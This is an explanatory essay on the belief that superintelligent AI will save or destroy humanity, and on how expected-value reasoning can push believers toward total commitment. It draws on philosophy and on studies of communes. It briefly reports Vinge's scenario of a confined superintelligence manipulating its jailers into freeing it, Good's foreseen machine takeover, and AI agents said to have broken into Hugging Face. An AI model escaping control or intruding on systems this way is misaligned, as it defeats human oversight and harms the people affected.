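# The belief that superintelligent AI will save or destroy humanity, and the demand for total commitment

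## The belief and its parts

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some people believe that it is coming soon, that it will either end death and poverty or end humanity, and that a few people can affect which. The idea took shape among mathematicians and science-fiction writers between the 1950s and the 1990s. By the autumn of 2026, researchers at leading AI companies were publicly warning of the threat to humanity, members of both parties in the US Congress were calling for regulation, and President Donald Trump had called the whole idea a hoax.

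Most people who hold the belief lead ordinary lives. In some it has grown into total commitment, which means putting a cause above all other claims on one's money, time, relationships, safety or judgement. A person can make this commitment alone or at the request of a high-demand group, meaning one that asks for large sacrifices and governs much of its members' lives. Such groups are often called "cults", but calling a group a cult condemns it before anyone has looked at what it asked for.

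Two overlapping movements have taken the belief more seriously than most. The rationalist community, which grew around the website LessWrong, aims to improve human reasoning and treats AI risk as a main concern. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the site in 2009, nine years after he wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, a statement for people who wanted to help bring superintelligence about. The other movement, effective altruism, uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its members give to global health or animal welfare, while others work to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its future prospects.

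The belief is easier to assess in pieces. It contains five claims:

1. Machines can far exceed human intelligence.
2. The change could be fast.
3. The outcome is close to all or nothing.
4. It will happen soon.
5. What a few people do now can alter it.

A person can accept some parts of this belief and reject others. Someone might expect machines to outdo humans at everything but think it will take two centuries. Another person might expect it within ten years but think that nobody outside a handful of companies can influence it.

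### Far beyond humans, and fast

In 1951 Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists the passage among the early arguments about AI risk. I. J. Good, a statistician who broke German codes with Turing in the Second World War, proposed how machines could come to far surpass people. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good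 called this an "intelligence explosion". The term now refers to the hypothesised process in which AI improves AI, each round faster or larger than the last, until superintelligence results.

The argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. If each round of redesign brings half the gain of the round before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first, and improvement slows almost to a stop. If every round instead brings an equal gain in half the time of the one before, and the first takes a year, all the later rounds, however many, fit into the following year. Good could not know which case real machines would resemble. He guessed, in a passage Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, that a machine of ordinary human ability could probably become ultraintelligent for about double the cost.

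In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used "the singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world beyond what people before it could predict. He thought the change would be very fast, and compared it with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas humans can simulate a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people behind in the same way, possibly within days. AI was only one of his routes to the singularity. Computer networks might "wake up", people might merge with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain.

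The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued instead from the history of technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. If each decade runs at twice the pace of the one before, the first counts for 20 years, the second for 40, and the tenth for 10,240, which makes 20,460 in all. Half of that comes from the last decade alone. If the doubling stops in 2050, the total drops to about 2,200, so Kurzweil's figure depends on the doubling continuing throughout the century. He argued that when one technology reaches its limits another takes over, as integrated circuits had taken over from earlier kinds of computing hardware.

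Vinge described how this might not happen. A single neuron may do far more computing than most researchers assumed. If so, the hardware of the 1990s fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress might then level off, leaving some very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

Klainerman (2026), a mathematician who doubts the singularity, grants in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that AI systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes. AlphaEvolve has proposed changes to algorithms used in training its underlying language model. But people set the objectives in each case, and Klainerman asks what objective anyone could have set that would lead a machine to discover calculus or evolution.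 He compares the singularity to the attempt to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can produce many of the components, but nobody can get them to sustain one another.

The comparison with a cell is imperfect, because half a cell does nothing, whereas a machine that does half the work of AI research lets people finish the other half sooner. But the human half then limits the pace. Even if machines did their half instantly, research would go only twice as fast. An explosion needs nearly the whole loop to run without people. In September 2026, *Prijeti li nam zaista AI apokalipsa?*, an explainer from the Croatian broadcaster N1, noted that companies had automated parts of the process but that none had automated the whole loop. According to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that internal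 results had made him more confident that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Outsiders can't easily check this, because he was interpreting his own company's results.

### All or nothing

Good's paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He later calls the machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most people who quote the passage leave out that condition, as Barrat complains.

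Vinge didn't think people could count on a superintelligent machine to be docile. He compared confining one to being locked in your house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, he wrote, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He didn't think built-in rules would work either, because strict rules would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the unrestricted one. Without control, the outcome would depend on what the machine did with its power. Vinge thought both the physical extinction of the human race and immortality were possible.

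He also imagined an outcome in between, in which human-like minds survive in niches, doing jobs for the larger ones. Doubters of the claim have more ordinary middle outcomes in mind. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, dismissed the extinction scenarios as fairly obvious nonsense, N1 reported. He still thought caution was warranted, because agents run by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, an online AI platform, in July 2026.

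Sorting every future into paradise or extinction leaves out the many serious harms short of extinction that expert panels describe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 specialists in late 2025. The panel judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

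### Soon

People in the field call their estimates of the years remaining "timelines". The early ones have a poor record. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he repeated a friend's remark that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising it within thirty years. In a 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted a date of about 2045.

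Surveys of researchers give similar dates. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected forecasts in 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly what others call artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that rewording a question can shift the answers a good deal.

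Events since then have favoured the shorter estimates, at least in mathematics. In 2025 a forecasting panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar award, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81 per cent, and another quarter at 30. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, and a month later it released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts. Klainerman, who reports the announcements, accepts that many of the claimed results are correct. He still doubts that AGI is close, because he thinks mathematics advances through new concepts, and a proof can settle a question without supplying any. His doubt may well hold up, but a sceptic in 2025 could also have doubted that AI would produce the proofs.

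### What a few people can do

Vinge argued that nobody could prevent the singularity. Every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. But he also wrote that "we are the initiators". He argued that small things start large avalanches and that people were free to arrange the initial conditions, though he added that it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

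This claim has the least evidence of the five. The panel of 272 experts offers some support for a weak version, that human choices matter, since with practical safeguards in place it put only five risks, instead of 18, above the 10 per cent line. But the experts gave most of the responsibility to AI developers and to governments and other rule-setting bodies, and their answers give little evidence of what one researcher or donor can change.

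Inside AI companies, the belief becomes a reason to compete. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, said Anthropic's staff feel they must build the technology themselves because "they believe no one else will act responsibly". CBS News reported his statement in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. This is one departing employee's account of his colleagues, though N1 quotes a policy director at an AI safety organisation who describes the same reasoning.

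### The same premises, in hope and in fear

Optimists and pessimists about superintelligence agree on more than their disputes suggest. Around 2000, event organisers liked to pair Kurzweil, as the optimist, with the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had argued in *Wired* magazine that people should give up certain technologies as too dangerous. Kurzweil recalled that he usually ended up defending Joy. When a Nobel laureate on one panel said that self-replicating machines were a hundred years off, Kurzweil replied that progress was accelerating, so a hundred years' worth would take about 25. He sided with Joy against the laureate on what the technology could do and how soon, though he and Joy disagreed about what to do.

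Hopeful and fearful believers both expect machines far beyond human ability to arrive soon and change the world quickly, with enormous stakes. These expectations don't determine what goals the machines will have. Someone who expects a solution to alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers or humanity want, can look forward to the same event that terrifies someone who doesn't. This leads them to disagree about what people should do now. Hopeful believers have reason to hurry, because people die every day whom a superintelligence might have saved, while fearful ones have reason to slow down.

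One person can hold both views, in turn or at the same time. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award and asked for a biographical note. He wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction" in the opening line of his old paper. He thought international competition would stop anyone from preventing the machines' takeover, and wrote that "we are lemmings". He could change his mind about the outcome without changing his argument for the intelligence explosion. The only evidence for this change of mind is the note, which nobody read aloud at the ceremony and which Barrat got from Good's longtime assistant.

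The same person can believe that superintelligent AI might save humanity and that it might destroy it. Vinge wrote in one essay that the best future he could imagine looked from another angle "a lot like the worst case". DailyAI reported that in the 2023 survey, 59 per cent of those who thought bad outcomes likelier than good still gave extremely good outcomes a chance of 5 per cent or more. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a one-sentence statement that year which set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and both continued to build AI.

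### The odds people give

The estimate that drew the most attention in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In a September post, he put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. CBS News reported that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Financial Express pointed out that the estimate was his own, not the company's. He later described the risk from existing models as low.

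Other AI researchers mostly give lower numbers. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over humanity's fate. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Depending on which of four versions of the question they were asked, 37.8 to 51.4 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Hubinger's figure covers ten years and the question had no such limit, so his figure is further from the median than it looks.

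The answer depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll, with a similar question, of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their average answer was 50.5 per cent. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap. Someone who talks mostly to people like these will meet few who think 5 per cent is reasonable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the survey question. Since such models learn from human writing, their answers are better evidence of what people have written than of what will happen.

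Nearly all these figures are far from certainty. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance thinks survival is nine times as likely. Given the survey's mean, at most 18 per cent of respondents could have answered 90 per cent or higher, and only if everyone else had answered zero, which they did not. The typical worried researcher therefore holds a moderate probability of a terrible outcome, like an engineer who thinks a bridge might fail and wants the work done before anyone drives across. Both this researcher and a person convinced of doom can sincerely say "AI could kill everyone". Klainerman is right to object to "sweeping predictions presented with unwarranted certainty", but a researcher who says 10 per cent, and adds that today's models pose little danger, has not made that kind of prediction.

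## How enormous stakes become a demand on one person

A researcher who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance may still conclude that she should give up everything else to improve the odds, and she can get there by multiplying. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. When one of the outcomes is the whole future of humanity, even a small probability can swamp everything else in the sum. The argument goes like this:

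1. The future could hold vast numbers of worthwhile lives.
2. A life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and the value of lives adds up.
3. Superintelligent AI could secure that future or destroy it.
4. My work or my money can improve the odds, if only slightly.
5. The best action is the one with the highest expected value.
6. So working on AI is better than anything else I could do.
7. I am obliged to do what is best, whatever it costs me.
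8. So I must give everything I can.

Lines 6 and 8 are conclusions, and the rest are premises. Someone can accept the first six lines and still reject the seventh, which is a claim about duty rather than AI.

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) put numbers on the early premises. He imagined a civilisation spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by thirteen zeros). Computers built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses roughly 10³⁸ potential lives, which Bostrom put at about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that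 a person could exist in a computer, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from numbers like these that utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, should put preventing extinction ahead of speeding up colonisation. A technology that brought colonisation forward by one second would still do more good than almost any charity. But galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now will change the date of colonisation by only years or decades. A delay of ten million years loses only 1 per cent of a billion years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Reducing existential risk therefore becomes "priority number one, two, three and four",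 and standard utilitarians "ought to focus all their efforts" on it.

That is close to a demand for total commitment, but Bostrom addressed it to utilitarians. He thought the argument also applied to many non-utilitarians, provided they add up the value of lives and don't discount the future much. The argument is weaker for anyone who thinks morality concerns only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. If none of those people will live to see space colonised, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom put that loss in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, and said someone with this view would have no easy answer about where to direct her efforts.

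He then added that if there is even a 1 per cent chance that some people alive today could enjoy billions of years of life, they have a great deal to lose from extinction, but also from dying of old age before the technology arrives. Someone who cares about them has to weigh safety against speed. Some accelerationists, who hold that AI should be built as fast as possible because delay lets people die or slows progress, go further and call delay a form of murder.

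Later writers have mostly dropped the part about delay. According to the entry on *astronomical waste* on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, people who use the phrase usually mean what humanity would lose by going extinct. Bostrom's paper contains no estimate of what one person can do about the loss from either delay or extinction.

### What an evening is worth

Suppose a billion people can live on Earth at a time, for a century each, and the planet stays habitable for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives, a small number by Bostrom's standards. Suppose also that by spending this evening on AI safety research, someone can raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a trillion (10¹²). Multiplying that by the number of future lives gives 10,000 expected lives saved. By that reckoning, going to the cinema instead is as bad as letting 10,000 people die.

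Nobody could measure a change of one in a trillion, but it isn't an extravagant claim. If 10,000 people each put in 10,000 such evenings, together they would improve the odds by a hundredth of a percentage point.

There are many ways to doubt the sum, and they have very different effects:

| Doubt | Expected lives saved by the evening |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| The future holds a tenth as many lives | 1,000 |
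| The evening has a hundredth of the effect | 100 |
| Both of these | 10 |
| The work is 51 per cent likely to help, 49 per cent likely to do equal harm | 200 |
| 50 per cent likely to help, 50 per cent to harm | 0 |
| 49 per cent likely to help, 51 per cent to harm | −200 |

The demand would survive even if she thought the danger much smaller than her colleagues do and her own talents modest. Suppose she instead spent the evening earning $200 and gave it to a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. In 2019 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that such a charity prevents the death of one young child for about $3,710, a figure the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2020) cites in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. Her $200 would save about one-nineteenth of a life. Even with both discounts in the table, the evening on AI safety comes out nearly 200 times better.

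Doubt about whether the work helps or harms reduces its expected value far more, because the huge number of lives at stake multiplies the harm as well as the benefit. If the evening's work has a 51 per cent chance of helping and a 49 per cent chance of harming, it saves 5,100 expected lives and loses 4,900. The net gain is 200, which is 98 per cent less than if the work were certain to help. At even odds the expected value is zero, however large the future is.

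This doubt is reasonable in the case of AI. Research that makes a system easier to control may also make it easier to sell, and so speed up the race to build a stronger one. Warnings about how powerful AI could become may attract people who want that power. Believers who join AI companies and believers who campaign against them can't all be right about whether their work helps or harms. The future may also go badly for those who live in it. Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living, and considered this a weak assumption.

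Bigger stakes can bring the demand back, though. If the future holds 10³⁸ lives, a 51–49 balance between helping and harming still gives one evening an expected value of 2 × 10²⁴ lives. A slight lean towards helping is therefore enough, provided the believer can trust it. But I doubt that anyone can tell 51 per cent from 49 on a question like this. If she can say only that the chance of helping is somewhere between 45 and 55 per cent, then with a future of 10¹⁶ lives, her evening could be worth anywhere from minus 1,000 lives to plus 1,000.

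Raising the stakes widens that range in both directions. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness, and a person in it cannot use the calculation to decide what to do.

When work is only slightly more likely to help than to harm, finding out which work helps can be worth more than doing more of it. Improving the odds of helping from 51 to 52 per cent doubles the expected value of every evening spent on it. Someone who finds the argument compelling therefore has a strong reason to listen to people who think her work is harmful. A group that asks its members for longer hours while discouraging questions about its direction has the wrong priorities.

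### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to save 10¹⁸ lives if you hand it over. Even if you think there is only a one in 10¹⁵ chance that he is telling the truth, handing it over would save 1,000 lives in expectation. If you lower your estimate, he can always promise to save more. Bostrom published a version in 2009, and the name refers to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that a chance of eternity in heaven outweighs any earthly reward.

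The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave the danger from AI a 5 per cent chance, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. That chance is too high for the danger to fit the description critics sometimes give it, a Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger asks for money by promising a huge but very unlikely reward. The difference one person makes is tiny, but so is the effect of one vote in a national election, and small contributions to a shared effort can add up. Payments to the mugger would not make anyone safer, even if a million people made them. The resemblance is closer when the person asking for money is also the only source for the size of the stakes and the odds that the money will help, because a larger promise is then a reason for more suspicion.

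The dispute behind the mugging is about fanaticism, philosophers' technical term for the rule that a tiny chance of a large enough good beats any certain good. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that effects on the far future matter most in today's choices, count objections to fanaticism among the strongest against their own view, according to a summary of Wilkinson's paper.

Wilkinson defends the rule. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research that has a minuscule chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of letting infinitely many happy minds exist in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value, though Wilkinson admits that choosing it goes strongly against his own intuition. But he thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on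 fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

Wilkinson's better arguments concern what a person must accept to reject fanaticism. Suppose you are very unsure how much happiness and suffering there has been in the world so far, including in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago. Nothing you do can change that amount. But if your uncertainty is spread widely enough, the long shot is more likely than the sure thing to bring the world's total value up to any given level. It is very hard to deny that such an option is better, so even an opponent of fanaticism must choose the long shot. She also knows that if she spent years studying the Indus Valley and settled the question, she would stop preferring the long shot, whatever she found. Wilkinson concludes that "the cure is worse than the disease", because he considers this position more absurd than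 fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are less willing to choose. In their story, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with a probability 0.1 per cent lower again, and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was similarly willing to keep doubling a bet.

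To avoid ending up there, you must refuse one of the swaps or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Refusing a swap means that at some point no prize, however large, could make up for a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call such views timid. They show that if a timid view puts a ceiling on how good extra years of life can be, it can favour a coin toss for 10¹⁰ happy years over one for 10⁸⁰, merely because losing the second toss brings one more second of misery. A timid person's choices can also depend on how many happy lives there are in galaxies she will never affect.

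Accepting every swap has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who could build a utopia or use the same resources to look for a way to create infinite value. The descendants are nearly sure, correctly, that no such way exists. If they follow the fanatical rule, they will probably put nearly everything into the search, and continue even as they grow more certain that it is hopeless. Doubting the rule may not help either. On one popular approach, a person treats doubt about moral theories like doubt about facts, by weighing what each theory implies. Beckstead and Thomas show that on this approach, giving any credence to a reckless theory can make her own preferences reckless. They add that this may be a reason to reject the approach.

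I don't think the demand on our researcher stands or falls with this dispute.

Suppose she rejects fanaticism and ignores any chance below one in a billion. One evening of her work has a one in a trillion chance of making the difference, so she ignores it. But the 100 million evenings that she and her colleagues could put in between them have a one in 10,000 chance, which she can't ignore. If each of them reasons alone, none does any work, and the group passes up something all its members think is worth doing.

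### From "this matters most" to "I owe everything"

Beckstead and Thomas rank gambles from better to worse. They don't commit to the view that a person ought, in general, to choose the best one, though they think this is often true. The seventh premise links the ranking to what a person ought to choose.

The usual complaint against the premise is the demandingness objection, which holds that a moral theory is less plausible if it leaves people no room for their own lives. Critics have raised it against Peter Singer since 1972, when he argued that people in rich countries should give to famine relief until giving more would mean sacrificing something of comparable moral importance. They object that this would take nearly everything those people have. A defender can reply that a duty can be inconvenient and still be a duty, since nobody thinks the price of a coat is an excuse for letting a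 child drown. But most people also think that someone who gives a kidney to a stranger has gone beyond her duty, which makes sense only if people are not always required to do what is best.

A limit on what morality can demand of a person survives astronomical stakes only if it doesn't scale with them. In 1982 the philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give their own interests more weight, by some multiple, than the good of others. With ordinary stakes this leaves a person plenty of freedom. But if an evening's work would save 10,000 lives in expectation, she could count her own interests a thousand times over and still have to work. By contrast, the pledge many effective altruists take, to give a tenth of their income, stays at a tenth whether the future holds a billion lives or 10³⁸.

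The stakes remain enormous even when multiplied by one person's small influence, but that small influence may still limit her duty. When thousands of people could work on a problem, an ordinary view of obligation is that each should do a fair share. The rationalist community has a rival idea, heroic responsibility, under which a person is responsible for the outcome even if she has done her part, so there is no point at which she may stop.

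Even someone who decides strictly by calculation has to take exhaustion seriously. A person who works every evening and burns out after two years has put in about 730 evenings, while one who works five evenings a week for twenty years has put in 5,200. The calculation therefore favours rest, friends and holidays, but only as far as they keep the work going. If superintelligence is two years away, however, the steady worker manages only 520 evenings before it arrives, and the one who works every evening manages 40 per cent more. A short deadline thus removes the reason to pace oneself. But some predicted deadlines have already passed, and a person who gives up rest for each new one will eventually have been doing so for twenty years.

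Tiredness also affects judgement. If overwork makes someone's choices only slightly worse, so that her projects go from 51 per cent likely to help to 49 per cent, the expected effect of each evening's work changes from 200 lives saved to 200 lost. Giving up sleep, savings and outside friends may give her more hours to work, but it also removes much of what would let her notice a mistake.

Someone who accepts the eighth line still needs another premise to get from "I must give everything I can" to "I must give everything to this group," namely that the group's work helps and helps more than the alternatives. The size of the future does not support that premise.

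### Rules against one's own reasoning

Under this calculation, no act is simply forbidden. If 10,000 lives justify a lost evening, they would seem to justify a lie or a theft, and a larger number might justify a killing. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, tried to block this step while still holding that consequences are what matter. He argued that humans evolved to believe they are acting for others while other drives steer the benefits to themselves. Revolutionaries, for example, sincerely think they are better than the corrupt rulers they overthrow, and then power corrupts them too. On this view, people should distrust their own reasoning most when it leads them to think that a normally terrible act is for the greater good.

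Suppose robbing a bank is for the best on one occasion in a thousand. A sincere person always recognises that occasion, but she also convinces herself to rob a bank on one in a hundred of the others. Over a thousand occasions, she will be convinced about eleven times and wrong about ten of those times. A flat rule against robbing banks will therefore serve her better than her own judgement.

Yudkowsky called such rules ethical injunctions, meaning rules against doing something even when it seems right. A few days later he gave another reason to follow them. Some acts, such as lying to oneself, usually seem beneficial but occasionally bring a disaster the person hadn't accounted for. He didn't think a clever person could fix this by allowing for these problems and calculating again, because she would be using the same unreliable mind. He also noticed that people who claim to have outgrown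 ordinary ethics always seem to want looser rules. Some of them had urged him to lie about the singularity to win support, and he thought they had no idea of the risks.

LessWrong's *ethical injunction* entry describes another benefit of rules without exceptions. Murderers confess to priests only because priests never testify. A priest might seem to save a life by breaking this rule to stop a murder, but if priests were known to make exceptions, murderers would stop confessing and priests would have nothing to reveal. Similarly, outsiders can believe the warnings of a movement that never lies for its cause.

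This is good advice, and someone who follows it won't commit murder for the sake of the future. But fanaticism exposes a gap in the argument, because someone who maximises expected value can accept that they are probably mistaken and still act. If the one justified robbery in eleven would save 10,000 lives, and the other ten would each cost a bank some money, robbing banks still has the higher expected value. Yudkowsky's argument works only if the mistaken robberies do damage on the same scale, for instance by discrediting everyone who works on the problem. They might, but the person considering the robbery would have to estimate that damage, and Yudkowsky has told us not to trust that person's judgement.

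Yudkowsky did not make the rules absolute. He discussed the Norwegian saboteurs who sank a ferry in the Second World War to keep heavy water from the German atomic programme. Eighteen people died, and the saboteurs had not warned the watchman who let them proceed. Yudkowsky could not bring himself to condemn them, and he doubted that any injunction could hold in every situation a human might face. Someone who believes that AI is about to kill everyone can easily think that her own situation is the exception.

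It is also unclear which rules deserve this protection. One reader objected at the time that people brought up to obey may want to include "never question our noble leader" among the rules nobody should think herself clever enough to break. A rule that members follow without weighing the consequences can protect them from their group's reasoning, but it can also shield the group from their criticism.

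And the rules he had in mind are mostly prohibitions, against killing, stealing and deceiving. They don't restrain a person who gives away her savings, stops seeing her family and works until she collapses, as long as she breaks no law and tells no lies.

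## What studies of apocalyptic and high-demand groups found

In the nineteenth century, thousands of Americans gave up their property, alcohol or sex to live in communes that promised a better way of life. Many communes fell apart within a few years, while others lasted for generations. Sociologists have compared them to study what keeps people committed to a demanding group, and how much of that commitment comes from belief.

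### Why some communes lasted

In *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter distinguished three kinds of commitment: to staying in a group, to its other members, and to its rules. She traced each kind to two processes, one that loosens members' ties to their old lives and one that binds them to the group.

| Commitment to | What loosens old ties | What creates new ones |
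|---|---|---|
| Staying | Sacrifice, such as giving up alcohol or sex | Investment, such as handing over property |
| The other members | Renunciation of outside relationships | Communion, through shared work and ritual |
| The rules | Mortification, such as confessing faults in public | Surrender to the group's authority |

In a 1972 book she compared 30 communes, counting those that lasted at least 25 years as successes. The nine successful communes had generally used more of these methods than the other 21. Several of the methods can keep members in a group even after they stop believing, because someone who has given up her house and stopped writing to her sister may have nowhere else to go.

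*Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) reviews later criticisms of Kanter's work. One critic pointed out that Kanter counted a commune as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any time. A commune that lasts a century has more chances to try celibacy than one that folds after two years, so some of the rules may be a result of survival rather than a cause of it. Bader, Mencken and Parker point out in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006) that all the communes that reached 25 years were religious, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the demands from the effect of the faith.

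The economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) explained how even a pointless demand could strengthen a group. Suppose each member of a choir gets one unit of enjoyment for every hour a week that its members practise on average. Five devoted singers practise ten hours a week and five casual ones practise two, so the average is six hours and everyone gets six units. The casual singers stay because another pastime would give them only four.

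Then the choir makes everyone wear a ridiculous hat all week. The hat lowers the benefit to each devoted singer by three units and to each casual singer by seven, because casual singers spend more of their time among outsiders. A casual singer can now get at most three units from the choir, so she leaves. Each devoted singer then gets ten units minus three, or seven, which is one more than before. The hat gets rid of free riders, people who enjoy what a group produces without doing their share of the work, even though it does nothing for the music.

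In 1994 Iannaccone applied the argument to churches. Strictness, he wrote, "increases commitment, raises levels of participation, and enables a group to offer more benefits" (quoted in Everyday Sociology Blog, *Strict vs. Lax Churches*, 2008). His model assumes rational members with no special religious motive, and he extended it to political parties, work groups and families. So heavy demands alone don't show that a leader is manipulating anyone. But the people whom strict demands drive out are those with the most friends outside, so the group loses its easiest source of outside opinion.

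Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested a related idea, that a sacrifice proves a member's sincerity because an insincere person wouldn't think it worth making. They collected the rules and rituals of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Religious communes that demanded more of their members tended to last longer, but secular communes that demanded more did not.

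The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge suggested that religious communes might have an advantage over secular ones because they "postpone potential failure until the next life", a phrase Bader and colleagues quote. Members of a secular commune expect a better life on earth and can see whether they are getting one.

Belief in superintelligence falls between the two. The promised rewards are in this world, so a believer can in principle discover that she was wrong. But nearly all of the rewards come after the singularity, and if the predicted year passes without a singularity, she can move the date.

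Evidence from modern communes gives less support to the idea that religion and strictness help groups survive. Bader and colleagues followed 454 American communes from 1995 to 2000, and 19 per cent closed in that time. Among religious communes, 86 per cent survived, compared with 78 per cent of the others. But religion had no significant direct effect when they compared communes of similar size, age and land ownership, among other things. The odds of survival were about two and a half times as high for communes that owned their land as for those that did not.

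The same analysis gives Iannaccone's theory little support. Communes that charged a joining fee had about twice the odds of surviving, and those that shared their income had about half the odds. With only 233 communes in the analysis, either difference could be due to chance. The sample also came from a directory that accepted only nonviolent groups that let their members leave, so it leaves out the groups of most concern here.

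A commune can also last a long time without doing its members any good. Rubin and colleagues therefore proposed measuring success by how satisfied members were, and surveyed 215 present-day communities, mostly through one representative each. They concluded that how a community made decisions mattered most. But all 13 statements in their satisfaction scale were about decision-making, so the result is partly built into the measure. According to Bader and colleagues, Benjamin Zablocki, another sociologist of communes, found that the best single predictor of whether a person would leave was how much love she received from the other members.

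### Bounded choice

*Bounded Choice* (2004), by the sociologist Janja Lalich, examines how people come to do something that would once have horrified them, a question that commune studies do little to answer. It compares Heaven's Gate with the Democratic Workers Party, a Marxist organisation to which Lalich had belonged for years. The leader of Heaven's Gate and 38 followers killed themselves in California in 1997, expecting to move on to a higher existence aboard a spacecraft.

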